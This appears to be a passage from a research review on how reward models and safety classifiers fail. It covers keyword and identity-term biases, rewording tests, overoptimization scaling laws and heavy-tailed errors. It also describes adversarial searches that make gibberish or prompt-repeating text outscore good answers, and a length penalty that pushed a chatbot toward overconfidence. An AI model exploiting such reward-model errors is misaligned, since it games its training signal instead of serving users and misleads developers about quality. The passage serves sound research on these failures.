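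Adversarial training had no measurable effect on the classifier's performance on ordinary stories. The first and last versions each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in a large random sample. That left hardly any room for improvement, and two misses are too few to estimate the true miss rate precisely, which could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Redwood achieved these low rates with very strict thresholds, rejecting any continuation that the classifier rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. These thresholds also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations, but readers found the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones.

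The project is good evidence that a learned score can be very reliable on typical text and still fail when somebody looks for failures. It also makes unclear labels a weaker explanation for such failures, since injury is a much clearer concept than toxicity. The remaining explanation is model size. Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of the failures came from the model's limited ability and that a larger model would do substantially better, but would still leave them "in qualitatively the same situation". They were judging the models of 2022 and had not tested this prediction.

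### The same labels at different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied model size but trained every model on the same number of labelled examples, 20,000 for each task. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. The tasks included recognizing spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. They then ran automated searches for a short string that would change a model's classification when added to the end of a text. In the main search, they looked for a separate string for each text, which is a harder test for the classifiers than Wallace and colleagues' triggers, where a single string had to work on many reviews.

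An attack counted as successful if it fooled a classifier on a text that the classifier had previously judged correctly. The main attack succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest Pythia model, but on less than 20% against the largest. The larger models' higher accuracy on unaltered reviews can't explain this difference, because the measure excludes texts that a model already got wrong.

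Results differed on other tasks. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on a simple task of judging which of two words was longer. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone does not reliably make a classifier robust.

Two of the tasks are especially relevant to reward models because they were built from human comparisons of chatbot responses. One was about which response was more helpful, and the other about which was more harmless. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat harder to fool on the harmlessness task, but not clearly so on the helpfulness task. The largest model got only about 71% of the unaltered examples right on each task.

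Adversarial training made much more difference than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current classifier and trained it on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, although each round took more computing power. Redwood's gains look smaller, but its contractors could write whatever they liked, while Howe and colleagues mostly tested their models on attacks similar to those used in training.

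Training spam classifiers on attacks protected them less well when the added string moved. Researchers trained the classifiers with the string at the end of the message, then tested them with it inserted 90% of the way through. Larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model had reliable protection when the string came at the start. The models had learned to resist a particular form of attack better than they had learned to ignore irrelevant text.

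Whether defenders can keep up depends on how much computing power each side spends. Let D be the power spent on adversarial training and A the power an attacker needs to fool the classifier 2% of the time. For spam, Howe and colleagues found a relationship of roughly this form:

A ∝ D^k, with k below 1

If k were 0.5, doubling D would multiply A by only 1.41, so an attacker who also doubled their resources would gain ground. Attackers gained ground in this way at every model size they tested. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more resources than defending it, though this extrapolates well beyond the models they tested.

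These experiments partly support the sceptic's objection. Pretraining reduces errors on unfamiliar topics and styles, and larger sentiment classifiers can be much harder to fool with added text. Recent chat models also seem to rely on keywords less than Perspective does, but they still rely on them at 14 billion parameters, well within the range of sizes developers use for reward models. However, Howe and colleagues didn't test negation or quotation, and Ye and colleagues didn't train their chat models on a common set of labels. The experiments therefore don't rule out that much larger toxicity classifiers would stop relying on keywords even with the old labels. Researchers have also varied the size of reward models, but mainly to study what happens when a system optimizes against them.

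## Do reward models also react to single words and rewording?

A reward model could share the classifiers' weaknesses even before anyone optimizes against it. The most direct way to look for keyword reliance is to score words on their own. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten openly available reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

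The ten models were good by the usual standards. Nine were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters. All ten were based on Google's Gemma 2 or versions of Meta's Llama 3. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens and Llama's has about 128,000. Both include pieces of words, computer code and emoji, so most of the possible answers are nonsense.

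### The best and worst answers

The highest-scoring answers were mostly sensible. A 2-billion-parameter model built on Gemma gave its top scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope". A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Llama, put "freedom" first and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores differed more between the models, going mainly to violent crimes, slurs and swear words in the Gemma model and to fragments of code in the Llama model. But both models also gave very low scores to some words for minorities. "Homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the Llama model's vocabulary, above only a piece of code.

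In all ten models, the scores were positively skewed: most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. In the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, "freedom" was about 6.3 standard deviations above the average, while the worst token was only about 2.9 below it. Christian and colleagues think this skew may be appropriate, since reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards the highest scores, where distinctions matter most. However, a reward model may be poor at telling a bad answer from a terrible one as a result.

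Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, in eight of the ten models when the question asked for the "greatest thing ever" and in all ten when it asked for the "best thing ever". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, the preference for common words remained in five models for "greatest", two for "best" and eight for "worst thing ever". They suggest that this preference carries over from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict which words are likely.

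### Do the scores follow the question?

A fixed keyword list would give each word w a weight k(w) that stays the same for every question x. The reward would then be:

r(x, w) = a(x) + k(w)

Changing the question could raise or lower all the scores together, through a(x), but it could never change how the words ranked. In the reward models, the ranking did change when the question asked for the worst thing ever, and negative words scored higher than positive ones. These models' scores therefore depend on what the question means, while the toy classifier's could not, because it gave "not" a weight of zero.

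But a model can follow the question and still penalize certain words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" scores 4 as the best thing ever and −6 as the worst, while "despair" scores −6 and 4. Each word averages −1 over the two questions. A word that the model penalizes under both questions might score −9 each time, for an average of −9. Christian and colleagues found many tokens that scored low on both questions and a few that scored high on both, such as "depends" and "impossible". A fragment of code deserves a low score as an answer to either question, so the important cases are ordinary words.

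The researchers report that identity terms can be among these cases, though their clearest example is a single word in the smallest model. When they searched for slightly longer answers, one of the lowest-scoring answers to each question contained "Jews". Both times the word was next to a fragment of code, which would have lowered the score anyway. A low score may also be correct, since calling Jews the worst thing ever is hateful and naming any one people as the greatest thing ever is at least strange.

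That defence is weaker for "homosexuals", which scored below tens of thousands of meaningless fragments in the Llama model. The word is dated and many people find it offensive, but a piece of code is still a worse answer. Christian and colleagues compare such results with the false alarms of hate speech detectors. They suspect that identity terms appear too often in the responses that annotators rejected, but they could not confirm this because developers document their training data poorly. Dixon and colleagues found a similar cause for the false alarms on "gay" in Wikipedia comments.

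### Compared with human rankings

To see how people would rank such answers, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons among about 7,500 subjects. The researchers had the reward models score the same subjects as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation:

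τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with each other. Leaving ties aside, a model put two subjects in the same order as people did about 65% of the time, and in the same order as another model about 78% of the time. So the models have a good deal in common that they don't share with the website's users. The models also agreed with people less about the worst subjects (a correlation of 0.08 for the bottom 100) than about the best (0.19 for the top 100). Most models placed the Holocaust, which people ranked last, well above the bottom.

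Some of the largest gaps involved sex and identity. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while its average rank across the ten models was about 6,591st. "Human sexual activity" was 45th for people and 5,913th for the models. The "Black people" result is better evidence of a problem with identity terms than the single-word results are, because the phrase is neutral and the average includes all ten models.

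It is still hard to say what the right rank would be. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and compared two subjects at a time. Choosing "Black people" over "sliced bread" is different from calling Black people the greatest thing ever. The researchers also picked this example out of thousands, and two rankings that agree only loosely will always contain some very large gaps, such as "electronics", which was 78th for people and 3,966th for the models. Comparing the models' rank for "Black people" with their ranks for other ethnic groups would be a better test for prejudice than comparing it with the human rank.

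Developers train reward models on whole responses, so a one-word answer is an unusual input, and that alone may explain some of the odd scores. We also can't infer from a word's low reward how the model would score a paragraph that contains it.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (October 2026) reports the rewards for identical full responses when only the race or gender named in the user's prompt changes. On average, the reward was about 0.24 higher when the prompt named a white or male person. A constant difference like this does no harm in GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, because GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher rewards to responses that had been written for the same version of the prompt, which does affect training because it rewards a chatbot for treating the groups differently.

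Each reward model has its own scale, so that 0.24 should not be compared with a figure for another model. In an extreme example, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an average occupational bias of 26.975 for one model and 0.002 for another. As its title indicates, a higher benchmark score does not guarantee less social bias.

### Explanations that have to mention stereotypes

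Toxicity classifiers often failed on text that quotes hate to denounce it. Reward models face a similar test when they score a chatbot's explanation of why a post is hateful, because a good explanation may have to spell out an ugly stereotype. In *HARM*, Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026) had four language models write explanations of about 31,000 social media posts, with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the models were given only the post. At the next, they were also told whether people had judged the post offensive. At the highest, they were also given the group and the stereotype that human annotators had identified.

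Two of the ten reward models from the vocabulary search, each with 8 billion parameters, then scored the explanations. When one explanation had used the stereotype and the other only the offensiveness label, the two models scored the one with the stereotype higher 23% and 28% of the time. Language models acting as judges did so in 11% of cases, though tied grades may partly explain that figure.

Rewards also tended to be higher when a separate detector rated an explanation inoffensive (correlations up to 0.45) and lower when the explanation's sentiment was negative (correlations as strong as −0.43). So on this task, the reward models behaved a little like sentiment classifiers. Vecchi and colleagues attribute this to training that emphasizes safety. They also report that sanitized explanations earned 37% higher rewards on average, but a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale with no natural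 zero.

The evidence that the reward models were wrong is weaker. Crowdworkers ranked explanations of 200 posts by how faithful they were to the post. For offensive posts, they preferred the explanation with the stereotype over the one with only the label 59% of the time. They ranked all the explanations in the order the researchers expected for only 21% of these posts, compared with about 17% by chance. Many of the annotations also failed quality checks. The reward models clearly leaned the opposite way from the crowdworkers, but the right answer isn't obvious here, as it is for *HateCheck*'s negated sentences.

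Vecchi and colleagues reversed the preference without retraining the whole model. One of the two reward models, ArmoRM, scores qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness separately and then combines the scores. The researchers trained a small add-on to combine them differently, and it favoured the explanation with the stereotype over the one with only the label 79% of the time. That is higher than the 59% among people because the researchers had trained the add-on to reproduce their assumed order. But the result suggests that much of the necessary information was already present in ArmoRM's separate scores.

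### Rewording a response

If a reward model judges meaning, rewording two responses without changing what they say should leave the better one ahead. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, checked this by altering the prompts and responses in RewardBench in 28 ways, which fall into three types:

- **Templates** add something irrelevant, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text or a random web address at the end.
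- **Natural variations** include paraphrases, typing errors and translation into Spanish and back.
- **Changes for particular subjects** include renaming the variables in a computer program and changing how a mathematical answer is laid out.

The tests covered ten leading reward models with about 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven gave each response a score, and three were language models that compared two responses and named the better one. Accuracy fell substantially for both kinds of model and at all sizes, and some changes brought it below the 50% expected from guessing. The models' ranking also shifted. Of the seven scoring models, the one that was most accurate on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

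On RewardBench's mathematics questions, a reward model can choose the correct solution because of its formatting. The correct solution always boxes its final answer, while the incorrect one puts it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. Models had been using the layout as a cue, much as a classifier can use a keyword, and the original benchmark couldn't detect this because the boxed solution was always the correct one.

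Some of the other changes are less fair tests. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of a correct program and "good" to every line of an incorrect one, which might also mislead a human reviewer in a hurry. Paraphrasing is closer to the natural variation in a chatbot's wording, and it did less damage. In a reward model the researchers trained, paraphrases lowered performance by 5 to 12 percentage points depending on the subject, while the other changes together lowered it by 9 to 22. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand, so a few may have changed the meaning. However, the researchers designed all the changes without looking at any model's scores, and a search that used the scores would probably find changes that do more damage.

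Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. Let s be the human rating of response y, and y′ the paraphrase. The loss was:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes any difference between the two versions. The researchers set α to 10, so consistency counts heavily. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly before and after the changes, for a standard reward model and one with the added penalty.

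| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, the penalty roughly halved the accuracy loss, from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. But more than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text, and accuracy on the altered text rose by only 3.6 points. On the safety questions, the penalty lowered accuracy on both versions, perhaps because the model's training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

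Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases, without listing biases in advance as Dixon and colleagues had to. Encouragingly, the model also became more robust to typing errors, misleading templates and other changes absent from its training. Almost all the improvement on Chat Hard was on these other changes, since the loss from paraphrases fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. A language model acting as judge preferred the more robust model's choices in up to 59% of cases across their tests.

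### Intended and unintended features

Wording can affect a reward for good or bad reasons. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured the two separately in a reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had released to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to label every text for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the target features, which the training was meant to instil. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features, which a model might learn by accident.

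They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the reward:

reward = α + β₁ · feature₁ + β₂ · feature₂ + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 if it doesn't, and α accounts for the prompt that the two responses share. The coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature's imprint, is therefore the difference in reward between texts with and without the feature when the other features are the same.

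Between the versions of the model from before and after training on Anthropic's comparisons, the imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training made the model give more weight to an intended feature, but it did not remove the influence of style. Rewarding eloquence is not clearly a fault, since people may reasonably prefer a well-written answer.

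The trained model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the comparisons, including 8% where it had agreed before training. Some of this disagreement is probably due to the labels. Where GPT-4 Turbo found a difference between the two responses, it agreed with the human annotator in 86% of the comparisons that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those that the reward model got wrong both times. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in 73% of all the comparisons, so many of the human choices may have been close to arbitrary.

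To test rewording, Revel and colleagues had another language model change the style of about 1,600 response pairs while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Of the five features they examined, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. If the rewriting made the preferred response less positive, the odds of the reward model switching to the wrong response rose by about 13%. This is a mild form of the dependence on tone that Vecchi and colleagues found. The reward model had only 435 million parameters, so this may be weak evidence about larger ones.

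### Preferences that come from pretraining

Pretraining can give a reward model preferences that nobody chose, although the sceptic's objections treat it as an advantage that reward models have over the older classifiers. In the vocabulary search, the Gemma model favoured "love" and the Llama model "freedom", although the same developer had trained both. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half positive and half negative.

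The researchers used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The Gemma models' ten best answers included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For negative questions the pattern reversed, which again shows that the scores depend on the question.

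The same difference appeared in the language models before anyone had turned them into reward models. To measure it, Christian and colleagues used a result from the theory of reinforcement learning. If training on a reward turns one language model into another, the change in an answer's log-probability reveals the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each question. They could therefore calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama:

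implied reward of an answer ∝ log P(answer, Llama) − log P(answer, Gemma)

They gave more weight to answers that at least one model was likely to produce, because the formula otherwise picks out junk answers. "Freedom" had a higher implied reward than "love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models they compared, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so making models larger doesn't seem to remove this kind of bias.

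Finally, they trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Training on more data left a smaller gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove it. Many reward models are trained on fewer.

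This is a different problem from keyword reliance. A model that prefers "freedom" and "liberty" to "love" and "family" is responding to a type of meaning, and neither preference is a mistake. But people's comparisons probably contained too little information about which matters more for even a perfect learner to learn a preference from them, so each reward model kept whatever preference it had from pretraining.

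The 100,000 figure may not hold for other models or other values. When the researchers added a Qwen model, it still differed from Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Another developer's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, although that developer used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities. Reward models from both families do well on RewardBench, so a developer who chooses between them by benchmark score would not notice the difference.

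## What happens when text is optimized against a reward model?

An error in a reward model does little harm if no chatbot writes the text that triggers it. Optimization makes such text more likely, because a system that favours high scores also favours the responses that the reward model overrates. How much this lowers quality depends on how the errors are distributed.

### Selecting on a score with errors

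Suppose each response has a true value V, and the reward model's score S adds an error E:

S = V + E

Let V and E be independent, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes half of the sum on average. The expected true value of a response with score s is therefore:

expected V = s/2

A response that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means a better response. Larger errors weaken this relationship without reversing it:

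expected V = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

If the errors have a variance of 9, a response that scores 4 is worth only 0.4 on average.

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which a chatbot writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the reward model's errors have variance 1, the best of 100 responses has an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. For the best of 10,000, the averages are 5.45 and 2.72. With a perfect reward model, the average true values would be 2.51 and 3.85, so the errors reduce the gain by 29% in both cases. The average true value still rises as n increases.

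This result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. A score of 10 could come from a good response with a large error (V = 5, E = 5) or from an average response with a huge one (V = 0, E = 10). With normal errors, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely. But if the probability density of large errors falls only in proportion to 1/E⁴, the second combination is about 17,000 times as likely as the first, so a very high score mostly reflects a very large error.

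Errors like these are called heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove what happens when a system accepts only responses that score above some threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to that of unselected responses. If the errors have a light enough tail, the average true value rises without limit, provided there is no limit to how good a response can be. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.)

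### Does staying close to the original model help?

Developers usually try to limit the damage from errors by penalizing a chatbot for moving too far from its original version. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where P(y) is the trained chatbot's probability of writing response y and Q(y) is the original's:

KL = Σ P(y) · ln (P(y) / Q(y))

The KL divergence is 0 if nothing has changed and about 3.6 for the best of 100 responses. Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

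Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty need not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original chatbot writes a response with an error of 10,000 once in a trillion times, and the trained chatbot writes it once in 1,000 times. The average reward rises by about 10, while the KL divergence is only about:

0.001 × ln (0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02

The other 999 responses are no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed, a response like this would be so improbable that the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 50,000. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, some version of the chatbot can always get an arbitrarily high reward this way, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They don't claim that training would find that version, and it couldn't exist if the reward had an upper limit.

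Researchers tested two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were roughly normal, as were the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search also found text with higher scores from the larger model, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. Writing it 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13.

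These results are reassuring about ordinary text, but the samples are too small to tell us much about errors that occur once in a million responses. They also measure the distribution of rewards rather than errors, although a light-tailed reward makes heavy-tailed errors unlikely. A bigger doubt is that the positive results require independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. For example, a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores may be a good guide while the extra length adds detail, but a bad one once it adds padding. Selecting for high reward could then make answers worse even if no single error were very large.

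### Using one reward model as the truth

The standard experiment on this question comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting human judgements at every stage of optimization would be very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

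The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the initial improvement and β the later decline (this β is unrelated to the penalty). For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. The gain would disappear at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion responses. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

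Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors can't produce such a decline, because the expected true value would keep rising with the score. Inconsistent labels can't explain it either. The gold model always marked the response it scored higher as the better one, so the labels had none of the contradictions that human raters introduce. A reward model can therefore fail under optimization even when its training labels are consistent.

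Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and more training data raised the scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons were equally robust, whether size or data had produced that loss. Size helped more consistently here than it did for classifiers under direct attack.

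A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It limited how far the language model moved from its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the KL penalty result may depend on their training settings.

The gold model and the smaller ones all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so text that exploited a mistake they shared would raise the gold score. The results could therefore be worse when judged by humans. The same pattern appears with a different judge and without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) trained language models directly on preference pairs, used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results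 well.

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the attainable gain is roughly proportional to:

√(min(ln M, K))

The reason is similar to the one in the best-of-n example. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution rises roughly with the square root of ln n. M pairwise comparisons cover at most 2M responses. Beyond some point, moving further from the original model can't help, because the data don't show which of the remaining responses are better.

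Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. If the formula holds more widely, adding data improves safety slowly, because going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M and so raises the attainable gain by only 41%. But the experiments used best-of-n sampling and a method that gives high-scoring responses more weight, so they did not test a chatbot that learns through reinforcement learning to write in new ways.

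### How bad can a high-scoring response be?

A falling gold score shows that quality declined on average, but not whether the text became useless or only slightly irritating. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for the worst failures of three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They trained a language model to write bad responses that the reward models would score highly, and compared this method with two milder tests. One was ordinary overoptimization, in which they trained a chatbot against the reward model for three times the optimal length of time. The other replaced words in a response with synonyms, a method designed to fool text classifiers.

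An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking response above an alternative but a judge preferred the alternative. The table shows the success rates in percent, with a separate column for each judge. The human judges were four annotators who saw 50 pairs for each method and didn't know which method had produced a response. The language models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B judged responses to 128 prompts, and their preferences counted only if they stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

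| Reward model | Method | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | Synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| 27 billion | Overoptimization | 20 | 32 | 14 |
| 27 billion | Trained attack | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 70 billion | Synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| 70 billion | Overoptimization | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| 70 billion | Trained attack | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| 340 billion | Synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |
| 340 billion | Overoptimization | 18 | 23 | 19 |
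| 340 billion | Trained attack | 79 | 76 | 82 |

Human judges found that the trained attack succeeded at least 79% of the time, even against the largest model. The 27-billion-parameter model could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter model could do the same for long texts with gibberish in the middle. The 340-billion-parameter model overrated text without punctuation, which seems a much less serious mistake, although the success rate counts it the same as the others.

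People judged the trained attack successful against the 70-billion-parameter reward model 83% of the time, but Llama 405B put the figure at only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the same text may also fool language models acting as judges. This reward model is also built on Llama, so the two might share some weaknesses. Whatever the reason, the gap suggests that experiments using one model to check another can miss failures that people would catch.

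Synonym substitutions succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time by human judgement. Small wording changes therefore seem to threaten these reward models less than they threatened the older classifiers, although *reWordBench* showed that rewording can still change which of two responses scores higher. Ordinary overoptimization was also fairly harmless. In a separate experiment with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found that the overoptimized chatbot often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Only 1% to 3% of its responses combined an above-average reward with a gold score far below average, compared with at least 93% for the trained attack.

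Attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. But the attack searched for responses that a second reward model scored low, so it was bound to favour errors that the two did not share. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss responses that every reward model overrates. The weak transfer therefore may not mean that each model's errors are specific to it and unlikely to come from flaws in labels that the models share.

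They then added about 1,000 of the bad responses to a reward model's training data, each paired with a better response, and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. In tests with human preference data, chatbots trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. In the gold-model experiment, chatbots' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality did not collapse later.

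This retraining used reward models with 8 billion parameters, so it didn't test whether the larger ones could be repaired. Adding more than about 1,000 bad responses made the resulting chatbots worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The whole process also took three times as much computing power as ordinary training. As with the retrained classifiers, a reward model that resists a familiar attack may not resist a new one.

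### High scores for gibberish

The trained attack mostly produced readable text. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched outside ordinary language and found meaningless text that scored higher than good answers. They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark.

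Two versions of the search each produced eight texts for each of 100 prompts, and the researchers compared the texts' scores with the score of an answer by OpenAI's GPT-5. Texts from the first version outscored GPT-5's answer 97.6% of the time on the Llama model and 97.9% on the Qwen model. For the second version, the figures were 100% and 92.9%. On the Llama model, GPT-5's answers had an average reward of 17.5, while the search's gibberish texts averaged 33.6 in one version and 43.8 in the other. One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, and the winning text was a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages.

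Random strings of tokens did not have this effect. On the Llama model, their average reward was −3.4 and none beat GPT-5's answer. On the Qwen model, 1% did. The reward models therefore rejected most nonsense but had rare, very large errors that only a search would find.

Like reinforcement learning, the search needed only the scores. But unlike ordinary training, it deliberately moved away from natural language and had no KL penalty. The high-scoring text that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 for 133 tokens, or roughly −10 per token. If the search's gibberish is about as improbable, a chatbot that wrote 2,048 tokens of it every time would have a KL divergence of around 20,000, compared with 10 for choosing the best of 60,000 responses. So ordinary training may never come near such errors, even though they are severe.

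Length also mattered, at least in the one setting where Zhang and colleagues tested it. They scored shortened versions of the gibberish, and even at 1,792 tokens its average reward was only about 7, well below that of GPT-5's answers. Adding the final 256 tokens raised the average to more than 30.

An earlier search for much shorter text had a milder result. After scoring single words, Christian and colleagues searched for the longer answers that one reward model with 2 billion parameters scored highest and lowest. The highest-scoring answers were often ungrammatical and full of emoji but recognizably on topic. For "What is the best thing ever?", the top answer included the phrases "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!". When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the highest-scoring answers tended to say that this was a matter of opinion. The lowest-scoring answers were mostly fragments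 of computer code.

So a strong search does not always produce meaningless text, and the score can still depend on the question even when the text is ungrammatical. The difference from the later result might come from the length of the text, the reward model or the search. Christian and colleagues describe their search as a proof of concept, and a handful of answers from one small model can't show which explanation is right.

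### When fixing one bias creates another

Adding examples or penalties can correct a known bias, but a chatbot may then exploit a related one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with length. They trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on the same Llama-based reward model that later gave gibberish high scores, and subtracted a penalty for every token:

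adjusted reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open-ended answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was correct. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length would have thought the correction had worked.

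Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues argue that it redirected the optimization towards confidence, because expressions of doubt add length and reward models tend to score them low. But some of the effect could have a simpler cause, since a length penalty directly rewards leaving out words, including doubts and useful reasoning, whether or not the reward model favours confidence. With λ = 8, the shorter responses avoided a penalty of about 2.7 points.

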